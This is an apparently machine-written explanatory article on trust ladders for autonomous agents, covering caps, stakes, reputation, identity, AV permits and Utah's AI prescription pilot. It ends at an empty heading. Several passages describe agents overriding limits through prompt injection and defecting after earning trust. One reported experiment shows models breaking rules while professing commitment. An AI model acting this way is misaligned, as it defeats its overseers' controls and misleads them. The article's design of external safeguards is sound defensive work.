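# Trust ladders for autonomous agents: how authority is earned through fresh proofs and stakes

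## What a trust ladder is and why agents need one

A trust ladder gives an autonomous agent authority in steps. An autonomous agent is a software system that acts for someone else without approval of each action; most current agents run on large language models. The agent starts with permission to do a few things that would do little harm if they went wrong. It gains authority as it shows that others can rely on it, through actions that somebody has checked and through money or standing it can lose, and it loses authority when it misbehaves. Designers also call this graduated authority, graduated autonomy or trust tiers. Similarly, a bank gives a new clerk a low signing limit and raises it after a year of clean work.

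### Agents that deal with strangers

Agents now buy data and computing and hire other agents. One widely used channel is x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. A server answers the request with a price, the buyer's software signs an authorization, and a third party called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million such payments across three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each.

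Much of that traffic is not commerce between agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money ran in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Hodge screened out self-payments and other suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million, and judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents.

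The parties number in the tens of thousands, and few of them know each other. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), using data collected in August 2026, reports 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers in 30 days of x402 payments on Base, about five sellers to each buyer. It also reports 386,665 agent identities registered under ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for public registries of agents. By early December, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a little-known live tracker, showed 2,361,344 registrations. It had shown 941,317 in October, but it appears to have changed how it counts in between, so the difference is not all growth.

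Registering an agent reveals little about who runs it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities are placeholders, and when ASPERN probed 2,520 agent hosts on 2 December, only 369 returned a successful response. Ratings also reveal little. Of the 236,855 agents for which the tracker found ratings, 217,906 had exactly one rater. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for limiting the influence of fake identities on agent payments, cites measurements in which over 98% of feedback records had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task.

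The usual safeguards between strangers are missing too. As Hodge points out, no person approves an x402 payment before it goes out, so there is no point at which to add a confirmation step or a review queue. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem that agents with different owners meet without a common identity provider, authorization policy, reputation system or means of settlement, and may advertise abilities that nobody can verify. One agent's output can then become another's instruction or reason to pay, so errors can spread from agent to agent.

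A trust ladder starts an unknown agent on work small enough that the relying party could tolerate the harm if it misjudged the agent. The alternatives are to refuse the agent, which is safe but leaves every newcomer without a way to build a record, or to grant it full authority based on its profile.

### The refund agent, and the terms

In a hypothetical example, a shop hires an outside provider it has never dealt with. The provider's agent reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop sets up three rungs, which cap a single refund at $20, $200 and $2,000. On the top rung, it also caps total refunds at $2,000 a day.

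The shop is the *relying party*, the party that must decide how much authority to give an agent. The provider is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent and gains or loses by what it does. A *rung* is a level of authority with a stated list of permitted actions and a limit on possible loss. The shop's *exposure* is the most it can lose to the agent before it can react, which depends on how fast the shop reacts as well as on the cap. If the agent issues fifty wrong refunds of $20 before anybody looks, the shop loses $1,000.

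The shop can learn about the agent in two ways. *Reputation* is a summary of the agent's past behaviour that others can consult, for example a score built from other shops' reports. *Fresh proof* is evidence, produced recently or on request, of what the agent is or does now, such as a check of yesterday's refunds against the orders or the agent's answer this morning to a test complaint. The difference matters because the provider may replace the underlying model, and the score would then describe the old system.

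A *stake* is something of value that the operator puts up in advance and loses if someone detects and proves misconduct. For example, the operator might leave a deposit with a neutral party. *Slashing* means taking all or part of that deposit as a penalty.

*Local trust* is trust computed from one relying party's own position and dealings, rather than a single score shown to everyone. The idea predates language-model agents. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) defines one agent's trust in another as a prediction that the other will provide good service. The first agent revises this prediction as outcomes arrive, partly because information comes in piecemeal and partly because the other agent may change its behaviour.

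Two of the terms name attacks. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities and poses as a different party with each. For example, the provider could register forty "shops" that all praise its agent. *Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Both are easy wherever creating an identity takes little money or effort.

### The loop that ladders share

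Designs differ in how many rungs they have and what they accept as evidence, but they follow the same cycle. Each rung limits exposure, and the agent's actions on that rung produce evidence. The relying party weighs this evidence together with the stake to decide on the next rung. If the agent misbehaves, it moves down and must produce new evidence to rise again.

The refund agent starts with a limit of $20 per refund. The shop checks each refund against the order and the complaint, and after enough correct refunds, with a deposit in place, it raises the limit to $200. If the shop then finds that the agent refunded orders that never existed, it lowers the limit back to $20 or removes the agent, and may claim the deposit.

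The step from evidence to promotion is the weak point in the cycle. A thousand correct refunds of $20 are good evidence that the agent can read an order, but much poorer evidence of what the provider will do once a single false refund is worth $2,000. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists this as one of the standard attacks on both stake and reputation, in which a party behaves well in small transactions and defects on a large one. If a ladder promotes on history alone, such a party can plan when to defect. This is the main argument for requiring more current proof and more money at risk on each higher rung, instead of relying only on the record from the rung below.

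Evidence about an agent also goes out of date, because an agent that served its users' aims yesterday may not do so tomorrow. Hu and Rong conclude that "trust should be earned repeatedly". They propose reassessing an agent from scratch after a security incident, a change of owner or new model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and putting it on probation after any major update.

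### Six sources of trust

Hu and Rong compared several protocols that agents use to find, pay and check one another, and sorted the grounds for trust in them into six types. Besides proof and stake, there are four others: brief, claim, reputation and constraint.

A *claim* is a statement in an agent's own profile about its identity, skills or policies. Claims are easy to produce and keep current, and they are the only practical source for some facts, such as whether the agent is free to take work. However, they may be false. A digital signature shows that nobody altered the profile in transit, but not that its contents are true, and a language model may misdescribe its abilities even when nobody intends to deceive.

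A *brief* is a signed credential, typically from a third party, such as an auditor's certificate that the refund agent passed a security review. It helps most at the start, when the agent has no track record, and prompting cannot produce a valid one. But a brief records a past finding and is only as reliable as its issuer. If the issuer is slow to revoke it, it can remain valid after the agent's behaviour has worsened. Readers may also apply it to work it never covered.

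Hu and Rong use *proof* to mean technical evidence that an agent took a particular action or has a particular property. The simpler kinds are signatures and logs that reveal tampering. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, can attest which code is running, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about data without disclosing the data. With proof, the shop doesn't need the agent's history. But proof requires computation and engineering, and it works only for tasks that someone can specify precisely enough to check. An operator may also log only favourable actions. Even a perfect proof establishes only integrity. It can show that the agent followed its refund policy exactly, but not that the policy was sensible or harmless.

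*Stake* differs from the other kinds of evidence because it affects the operator's incentives. The 2014 paper on evidence-based trust states that its model helps tell good agents from bad ones but does not directly make them behave well. A deposit gives operators a reason to do so, and willingness to post one is also a signal of trustworthiness. According to Hu and Rong, a deposit works only if someone detects the fault and determines who is to blame, the possible loss exceeds the gain from cheating, and the operator cares about the money, which an attacker who wants to cause damage may not. The penalty also comes after the harm, and large stakes keep poorer operators out.

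*Reputation* can cover qualities that no formal check can measure, such as whether customers found the agent's explanations clear. It also works as an informal stake, since an operator with a good name has something to lose. But it depends on honest feedback and lasting identities, is slow to reflect recent events, and provides no information about newcomers.

The last of the six, *constraint*, is a technical limit on what the agent can do. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund above $20, the limit holds whether the agent is honest, mistaken or the victim of prompt injection, in which an agent treats hostile text, such as part of a customer's message, as an instruction. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. A month in which the system blocked every large refund doesn't show how the agent would have behaved without the limit. The limit also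 doesn't prevent harm from the refunds it allows, such as a steady run of $20 refunds to the wrong people.

Their conclusion is that no one source is enough, and a ladder is a fairly natural way to combine them. Constraint builds the rung. Claims and briefs help to decide whether a newcomer may step onto the lowest one, proof and reputation supply the evidence for moving up, and stake changes what the operator stands to gain by cheating after the move. Hu and Rong themselves propose "trust tiers" in which higher privileges require stronger credentials, more extensive proofs, a higher stake and a better reputation, and they sketch four:

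- T0 covers reading and drafting, on claims and whatever credentials exist.
- T1 allows small, reversible payments against a small refundable bond.
- T2 requires strong technical checks on each transaction and a stake or insurance set by the worst-case loss.
- T3, for critical work, adds human approval and hard limits that nobody can override.

These tiers are based on how dangerous an action is. When an agent attempts something beyond its current tier, the platform stops it and requires more checks before letting it proceed. A rung describes the agent's standing. The refund ladder needs both, since the shop has to know what a $2,000 refund requires and whether this agent has met the requirement.

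### A public record and a private threshold

Two shops can look at the same record and reasonably choose different rungs for an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, accounts for this by separating reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that whoever delegates the task sets according to the context, so an agent with a high reputation may still fall short for a particular high-stakes job.

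The paper also defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will carry out the task as intended. This belief is separate from the threshold, which is the level of trust the delegator requires. Suppose the refund shop believes that one refund in a hundred will be wrong and that each wrong one loses the full cap. The expected loss per refund is then 20 cents on the bottom rung, $2 on the middle rung and $20 on the top. If a member of staff costs $4 per refund, handing the work to the agent saves money on the lower two rungs but loses money on the top one, where the shop would need an error rate below one in 500. A shop whose staff cost $10 per refund could accept an error rate of one in 200 on that rung. Both shops may see the same public record, but each forms its own belief from it and sets its own threshold.

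Tomašev and colleagues derive what they call graduated authority from this distinction. Agents that have earned little trust work under strict constraints, such as caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation operate with minimal intervention. The relying party benefits too, because it does less monitoring and verification as its trust grows. An agent keeps its permissions only while it maintains the required level of trust. If its reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker cancels its active permissions, including those it has passed on to other agents.

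The two papers disagree about how much an agent's reputation should count. Hu and Rong would let it affect the agent's ranking, its rate limits and how often someone samples its work, but would never let it waive a core safeguard. The disagreement is limited, though. Tomašev and colleagues reserve standing permissions for routine, reversible work, and in high-stakes domains they want access granted for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate. Hu and Rong, in turn, let a minimal reputation help lift the probation caps at T1. The papers still differ on the middle of the ladder, where the $200 refund sits. There the state of the public registries favours Hu and Rong, because a score that rests on a single rater, with no payment or task behind the rating, is a poor reason to check an agent less.

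## Dividing authority into rungs and capping the loss on each

The shop in the refund example set its rungs at $20, $200 and $2,000. Value is the easiest basis for a ladder because every refund already has an amount. But the loss from a mistake also depends on the kind of action, whether anyone can undo it and how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

### Drawing the lines

The kind of action matters because some harms can't be measured in dollars. The agent spends nothing when it looks up an order, but if it gives one customer's address to another, the shop cannot take the address back. The rung's list of permitted actions can prevent this, which a dollar limit cannot do. The bottom rung might let the agent read the current customer's orders, draft replies and refund up to $20 to the original card, and the shop's systems would refuse everything else.

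Two actions of equal value can belong on different rungs if one is easier to reverse. The shop can cancel $200 of store credit until the customer spends it, but it is unlikely to recover a $200 card refund without the customer's help. It could therefore let the agent issue the credit one rung earlier than the refund.

Time to detection is easier to overlook, and it depends largely on who has a reason to complain. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably write back the same day, but one who receives money by mistake may well keep quiet. The shop then finds out only when somebody compares the refunds with the returned goods. If that happens at the end of each month, a mistaken refund can go unnoticed for 30 days. The shop has to set its limits for the error that takes longer to detect.

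### From caps to exposure

A cap on each refund limits the damage from one mistake but allows any number of mistakes. To limit the total, the shop needs a cap over time, and its exposure is then:

exposure = daily cap × days to detection

Detection time here is the time from the first bad refund until the shop stops the agent. On the top rung, the cap is $2,000 a day and detection takes three days, so the exposure is $6,000.

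The shop's two lower rungs have no daily cap, so an agent on them can issue refunds around the clock. One $20 refund a minute comes to $86,400 over three days, more than fourteen times the exposure on the top rung. The shop therefore risks more on a new agent than on one with a long record. Daily caps of $100 and $500 on the lower rungs would cut their three-day exposure to $300 and $1,500.

The shop can also work out the cap from the most it can afford to lose. If that is $1,500 and the shop needs three days to notice a problem, it should set the cap at $500 a day. If it then starts checking refunds every day, it can raise the cap to $1,500 a day without risking more money, even if it trusts the agent no more than before.

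A $2,000 daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, so a 72-hour run that touches four calendar days can cost $8,000. A rolling 24-hour limit keeps the loss to $6,000. The cap also has to cover all of one operator's agents together, since five agents with separate $2,000 limits could lose $30,000 over the same 72 hours.

The result is a ceiling on the loss, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of detection time. A careful thief would keep false refunds rare and ordinary-looking, so detection could take three months rather than three days.

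### One ladder or several

Suppose the agent handles refunds well for three months, and the provider then offers to have it negotiate contracts with the shop's suppliers. If one ladder covered all its work, the agent would start negotiating at its present rung, though its refund record gives little reason for that. Handling refunds shows whether it can match a complaint to an order, but negotiating a contract requires judgment about terms whose faults may not show for a year. A single ladder also lets a dishonest operator earn authority through easy work and use it where cheating is more profitable.

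Separate ladders for each kind of action avoid both problems, but they need more evidence. If the shop wants 200 checked actions before a promotion and recognises ten kinds of action, it must check 2,000 actions to move the agent up one rung on every ladder. The agent may never leave the bottom rung for rare kinds of work. The losses allowed under each ladder's cap also add up, so the shop still needs an overall limit.

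A reasonable compromise is to group actions that need the same skills and fail in the same ways, and to let some evidence count across groups. Evidence of dishonesty should count in every group. If the provider falsified its refund logs, for example, the shop has good reason to demote the agent on every ladder. The shop need only demote it on the invoice ladder if it merely misreads foreign invoices.

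### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

A system separate from the agent should enforce these caps, because they give little protection if the agent enforces them itself. A prompt injection can override an instruction never to refund more than $500 a day, and an agent that keeps its own running total may miscount or lose the total when it restarts. The separate system is usually the payment service, which keeps the count and can refuse a request. The agent's credentials should let it request refunds but not change the limit.

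The shop also has to count every way the agent can give value away. If the agent can issue discount codes through the marketing system, a cap in the payment service limits only part of the loss.

Even an external limit can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose $1,000 remains of the day's allowance and two copies of the agent each request a $1,000 refund. If the service checks both requests before it records either, both go through. To prevent this, the protocol proposed in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) requires atomic operations, in which the service checks the limit and records the payment as a single step.

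### Two Internet-Drafts

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is not itself a standard. Its contents can change quickly, and it lapses within six months unless its author renews it. In June 2026 Sharif published a broader draft, *ATTP* (2026), to replace the first version of the payment draft, then reissued the payment draft in August.

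The payment draft gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, which determines its level and its caps. The last column below multiplies the daily cap by three days.

| Level | Score | Cap per payment | Cap per day | Exposure over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | $1,500 |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
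| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Sharif estimates the greatest likely loss at each level as one day's cap, which assumes that somebody notices within a day. In the draft, Sharif calls these the worst-case figures for a thief who has stolen an agent's credentials and imitates its usual behaviour perfectly. But anomaly detection is least likely to catch such a thief within a day, so the real worst case is larger.

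The top step is also steep. The daily cap rises tenfold from L1 to L2 and from L2 to L3, then fortyfold from L3 to L4. To reach L4, an agent must spend at least 7 days at L1, 14 at L2 and 30 at L3, a total of 51 days, although the draft gives the figure as more than 60. Sharif admits that a patient fraudster could do this, but suggests that two months of honest operation may cost more than the fraud would bring in. This seems optimistic when an agent could take up to $200,000 on its first day at L4, even with the stricter auditing the draft requires there.

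Other parts of the design are sounder. The daily cap uses a rolling 24-hour window, and a further cap covers all of one developer's agents together, though the draft gives no figure for it. The scores come from a central service, which Sharif keeps out of the payment path. If that service goes down, platforms should refuse new agents and use stored scores for known ones. However, an agent that loses its standing during an outage may keep its old limits until the service returns.

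*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes three tiers based on proof of identity rather than conduct. The party registering a Tier 1 agent must prove, for example, that it controls a particular internet domain. Tier 1 agents are eligible to make financial transactions. A Tier 2 agent only names the organisation it belongs to, and without a further certificate it can do little more than query documents. Tier 3 is for testing.

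A separate score between 0 and 1 measures conduct, so an agent can have a well-proven identity and a bad record. Hood sets no money limits and leaves each relying party to decide what a given score permits. The draft also doesn't specify how an agent moves between tiers. It is therefore closer to an entry check than to a full ladder, and a shop could use it alongside caps like Sharif's.

Hood usefully adds that the greater the possible loss from an action, the more recent the score should be. The draft recommends a score no more than 24 hours old for reading, five minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for purchases. However, it lets the issuer refresh purchasing agents' scores as rarely as once every five minutes. A score on that schedule would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time.

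### California's driverless-car permits

Sharif's ladder raises the amount an agent can spend, while California's ladder for driverless cars mainly changes how quickly a person can step in. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes three permits in ascending order: testing with a safety driver, testing with no driver, and full deployment. A safety driver can take over within seconds, but on the two higher rungs the car may have nobody at the wheel.

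California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some provisions took effect immediately and others were due over the following months, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Most manufacturers must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before they test without one. Automotive Fleet reports that the driverless phase requires another 50,000 miles, and that heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

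A light vehicle thus needs a total of 100,000 miles before driverless commercial deployment, and a heavy one needs a million. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that at least 200,000 of the million must be in California. Each kind of work has its own ladder, with ten times the evidence required where a crash could do more harm.

Mileage is a crude test because fatal crashes are too rare for 50,000 miles to tell us much about their rate. The rules therefore also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Certain changes require a modified permit, which lets the DMV consider whether the old miles still count. The DMV can revoke a permit if testing or deployment poses an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard.

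California's Vehicle Code also requires a manufacturer to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, for example through a surety bond. The amount is the same for testing and deployment and does not grow with the fleet, so the coverage per vehicle shrinks as a company adds cars.

The DMV had already moved a company down the ladder in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect it went back to the bottom rung.

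The DMV said the video Cruise first showed it ended when the car stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Either way, Cruise's driverless permits stayed in force for 22 days after the crash. A relying party that depends on the operator to report its own failures should allow for that delay when it estimates detection time.

### Utah's prescription renewals

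Utah has built a ladder around the moment at which a doctor checks the work. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the health company Doctronic signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of 192 drugs. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The state announced the launch on 6 January 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The agreement sets out three phases:

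- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Exposure grows with each phase. In phase one, a bad renewal reaches a patient only if the doctor also misses it. In phase two, patients may take the wrong drug until the renewal is reviewed. In phase three, doctors never see most errors. If they check a random 5% of renewals, about 20 bad ones go out for each one they see, or about ten if they check 10%.

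The agreement also sets a single count of 250 patients for the whole list, which runs from vitamins to drugs that prevent blood clots. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported instead that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would have meant 2,250 reviews before issue across the nine classes. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents clots, so if patients were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the 250 would be taking one. A system could pass phase one with very little evidence about the drugs where a mistake is most dangerous.

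The conditions for promotion are vague as well. The agreement lists measures to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins.

That letter was a reply to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had called in April for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for phase one, but it does not cover the later phases. One of the board's concerns was that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. This harm is slow to detect because each renewal can look correct by itself. As a safeguard, the state still requires patients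 to see a physician at regular intervals.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The agreement does not require such insurance, but it obliges Doctronic to protect the state agencies from claims and leaves injured patients their usual legal remedies. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary is cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

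Early results are encouraging but limited. About three months in, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under hostile use, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Figures released in May for the first five months show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of all requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

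Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has started an independent one. If the remaining 3% is a fair estimate of doubtful renewals, phase three would send out about 30 of them in every thousand, and its monthly sample would include two or three. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

Utah has since extended the approach with three more pilots, announced in October 2026. In one, another company, August AI, will renew maintenance drugs for stable adults. Prescribers will again review refills before they are issued at first, and only after they are issued in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The other two pilots cover acne care and postpartum physical therapy, according to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.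 The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because it lets an AI prescribe certain drugs instead of only renewing them.

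## Deciding whose record it is

A bad record deters only an operator that cannot shed it cheaply. When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company could not come back under another name, but the operator of a software agent often can. Suppose the refund agent's provider steals $6,000 on the top rung, then registers a new agent for free. If the climb back takes 60 days, and the top rung earns the provider $20 a day more than the bottom one, the provider loses at most $1,200 by starting over, so the theft is still profitable.

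### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honest people lose when pseudonyms are free. In their model, a large population is paired at random each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

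If nobody can change names, players stay honest when everyone cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who behaved last round, and cheats anyone who didn't. A player who cheats then gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, this rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone cooperates again. The players could threaten to stop all cooperation after any offence, but in a large population somebody slips in almost every round, so cooperation would soon end for everyone.

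A convention of paying dues survives these slips. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them in a share q of the rounds. Anyone who changes names has to pay again, and this deters cheating if the expected cost matches the 1 point gained:

(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) = 1

The first term is the chance that the player is still around next round. The last term is the average number of points a player loses by being new in a round with dues: 2 when meeting an established player, and 1 when meeting another newcomer, because an established player could have cheated that newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each round, about 58% of rounds must have dues.

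Honest newcomers lose out too, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave and 14% when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable convention does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes happen.

The bottom rung of a trust ladder is a form of dues. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than dues that go to established players, because keeping early dealings small wastes value those players could have received. However, players in their model use reputation only as an incentive and learn nothing about one another's skill. A shop learns something from a newcomer's $20 refunds, so the model overstates the waste.

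### One name per person

Their preferred remedy is an intermediary that certifies one name for each person in each arena, such as a single marketplace, and never replaces it. People can still use ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so honest players choose certified ones. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, because a cheat cannot get a second certified name and pose as one of them.

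The name need not reveal its owner. The applicant can use a technique called a blind signature, in which she proves who she is and submits the new name in scrambled form. The intermediary signs it without seeing the name, and she then unscrambles the signed name. The intermediary knows that she has a name but not which one, though it could guess if she used the name immediately. Moore (2018) says more generally that an identity can be durable without being a real name, and that linking it across settings is a separate matter. A broader arena makes a bad record follow its owner further, but it also lets observers connect activities that the owner would rather keep apart.

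With agents, the "person" is usually a company, and one owner can set up several companies. The intermediary would therefore have to identify the people who control each company.

Doing without an intermediary rarely works, though it would be simpler. Douceur showed why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Without an authority, a shop can tell two remote parties apart only by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the shop tests them at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machines and pass as any number.

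Vouching has the same weakness. If the shop accepts anyone whom ten accepted parties vouch for, an attacker who gets ten names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can show a different name to each group of ten and get 100 names accepted. Douceur concluded that the tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and check everyone at once, which no large system can arrange.

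Some systems depend on an implicit authority. A limit of one agent per internet address, for example, relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and fails if they hand them out freely. An explicit authority must ensure that each party gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing this. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

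### Key, operator, model or configuration

An operator can keep a single name and still change nearly everything behind it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the agent configured from it, the running copy and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. A relying party could attach the record to several of these, or just to the agent's cryptographic key.

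A record is easiest to attach to a key, since anyone can check a signature without learning who made it. But someone can steal the key, and an operator can sell it or let a different agent use it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, which would mix several agents' work in one record.

The case for attaching the record to the operator is mainly legal. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that an agent has no legal existence of its own, so the question is whose authority it carries and within what limits. An operator can pay damages, and it outlasts any model. However, they also compare agents to doctors in a hospital. The hospital is accountable, but patients still want to know which doctor is good. Similarly, a provider with a thousand agents may have a good average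 record even if one of its refund agents is terrible. It can also be unclear whether the operator is the company that built the agent, the one that deployed it or the user who configured it.

A record for each model version would let relying parties pool evidence from everyone who uses that model. But a model has no stake to forfeit, and an operator with a dishonest prompt would benefit from the model's good record. Leaving the model out of the record is risky too. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, the proposed registry standard, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its underlying model. Another participant replied that validators could check the model where it matters, and that users could otherwise rely on reputation. This reply is weak because the agent may have earned its reputation with a model it no longer uses.

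The remaining choice is the whole configuration, meaning the model with its prompt, memory and tools. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona and memories of resisting pressure, then tested them on 96 multiple-choice workplace scenarios, many of which put them under pressure to break a rule. Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%, while a swap between DeepSeek and GLM made no measurable difference.

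All three models professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the agent whether it has changed is useless. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two, which suggests that a prompt's record doesn't carry over to a new model either. The experiment was small, and the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek barely reached statistical significance.

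The drawback is that operators constantly change prompts and tools, so under a strict rule every agent would always count as new. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, instead treat an agent as its identity, memory and versioned code, with the model as a replaceable part. Their agent kept its memory and task history when they moved it to another server and another model, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish that it behaves the same way. This continuity helps settle who is responsible for the agent's past actions, but not how well it will handle future refunds.

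A shop can meet both needs by keeping two records. The operator's record covers honesty, such as whether the provider reports faults and pays claims. The configuration's record covers how well this model does the work with this prompt and these tools. The key only points to both records, and the shop sets the rung by the weaker record.

### What a change should reset

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that Hu and Rong's rule of starting from scratch is sometimes too strict when the model changes. The amounts below are rules of thumb, not measured values.

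| Change | Operator's record | Configuration's past successes | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key only | Keep | Keep all | Same, once the operator has cancelled the old key |
| Prompt reworded, same policy | Keep | Keep three quarters | Same, with extra checks for a week |
| Prompt sets a new refund policy | Keep | Keep a quarter | One rung down |
| New model | Keep | Keep none at first, up to half after a side-by-side test | Bottom, or one rung down after a good test |
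| New tool | Keep | Keep all for work the tool cannot affect, none for the rest | Bottom for the new kind of action |
| Identity sold | Use the buyer's own | Keep none | Bottom |

If the agent has made 200 correct refunds, a new refund policy would leave it with credit for 50. The discount should apply only to successes. If a reset also erased failures, an operator could clear the agent's failures after every bad week by editing its prompt.

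The row for tools needs care, because a new tool can affect work the agent already handled well. If an agent that issues refunds can now read web pages, a prompt injection on a page could affect those refunds.

A side-by-side test has to be large. If the old model errs in 3% of cases and the new one in 6%, a test of 50 cases on each would produce an average of 1.5 errors from the old model and 3 from the new, a gap that could easily be chance. The shop would need about 750 cases on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also has to know that the model has changed. An operator may not disclose the change, and only fresh proofs can reveal it.

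*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats an agent's identity as a versioned contract under which an authorised update may create a new version but an untrusted request must not. So if a customer's message rewrites the agent's instructions, the shop should record a failure rather than a new version.

### Identities for sale and records in pieces

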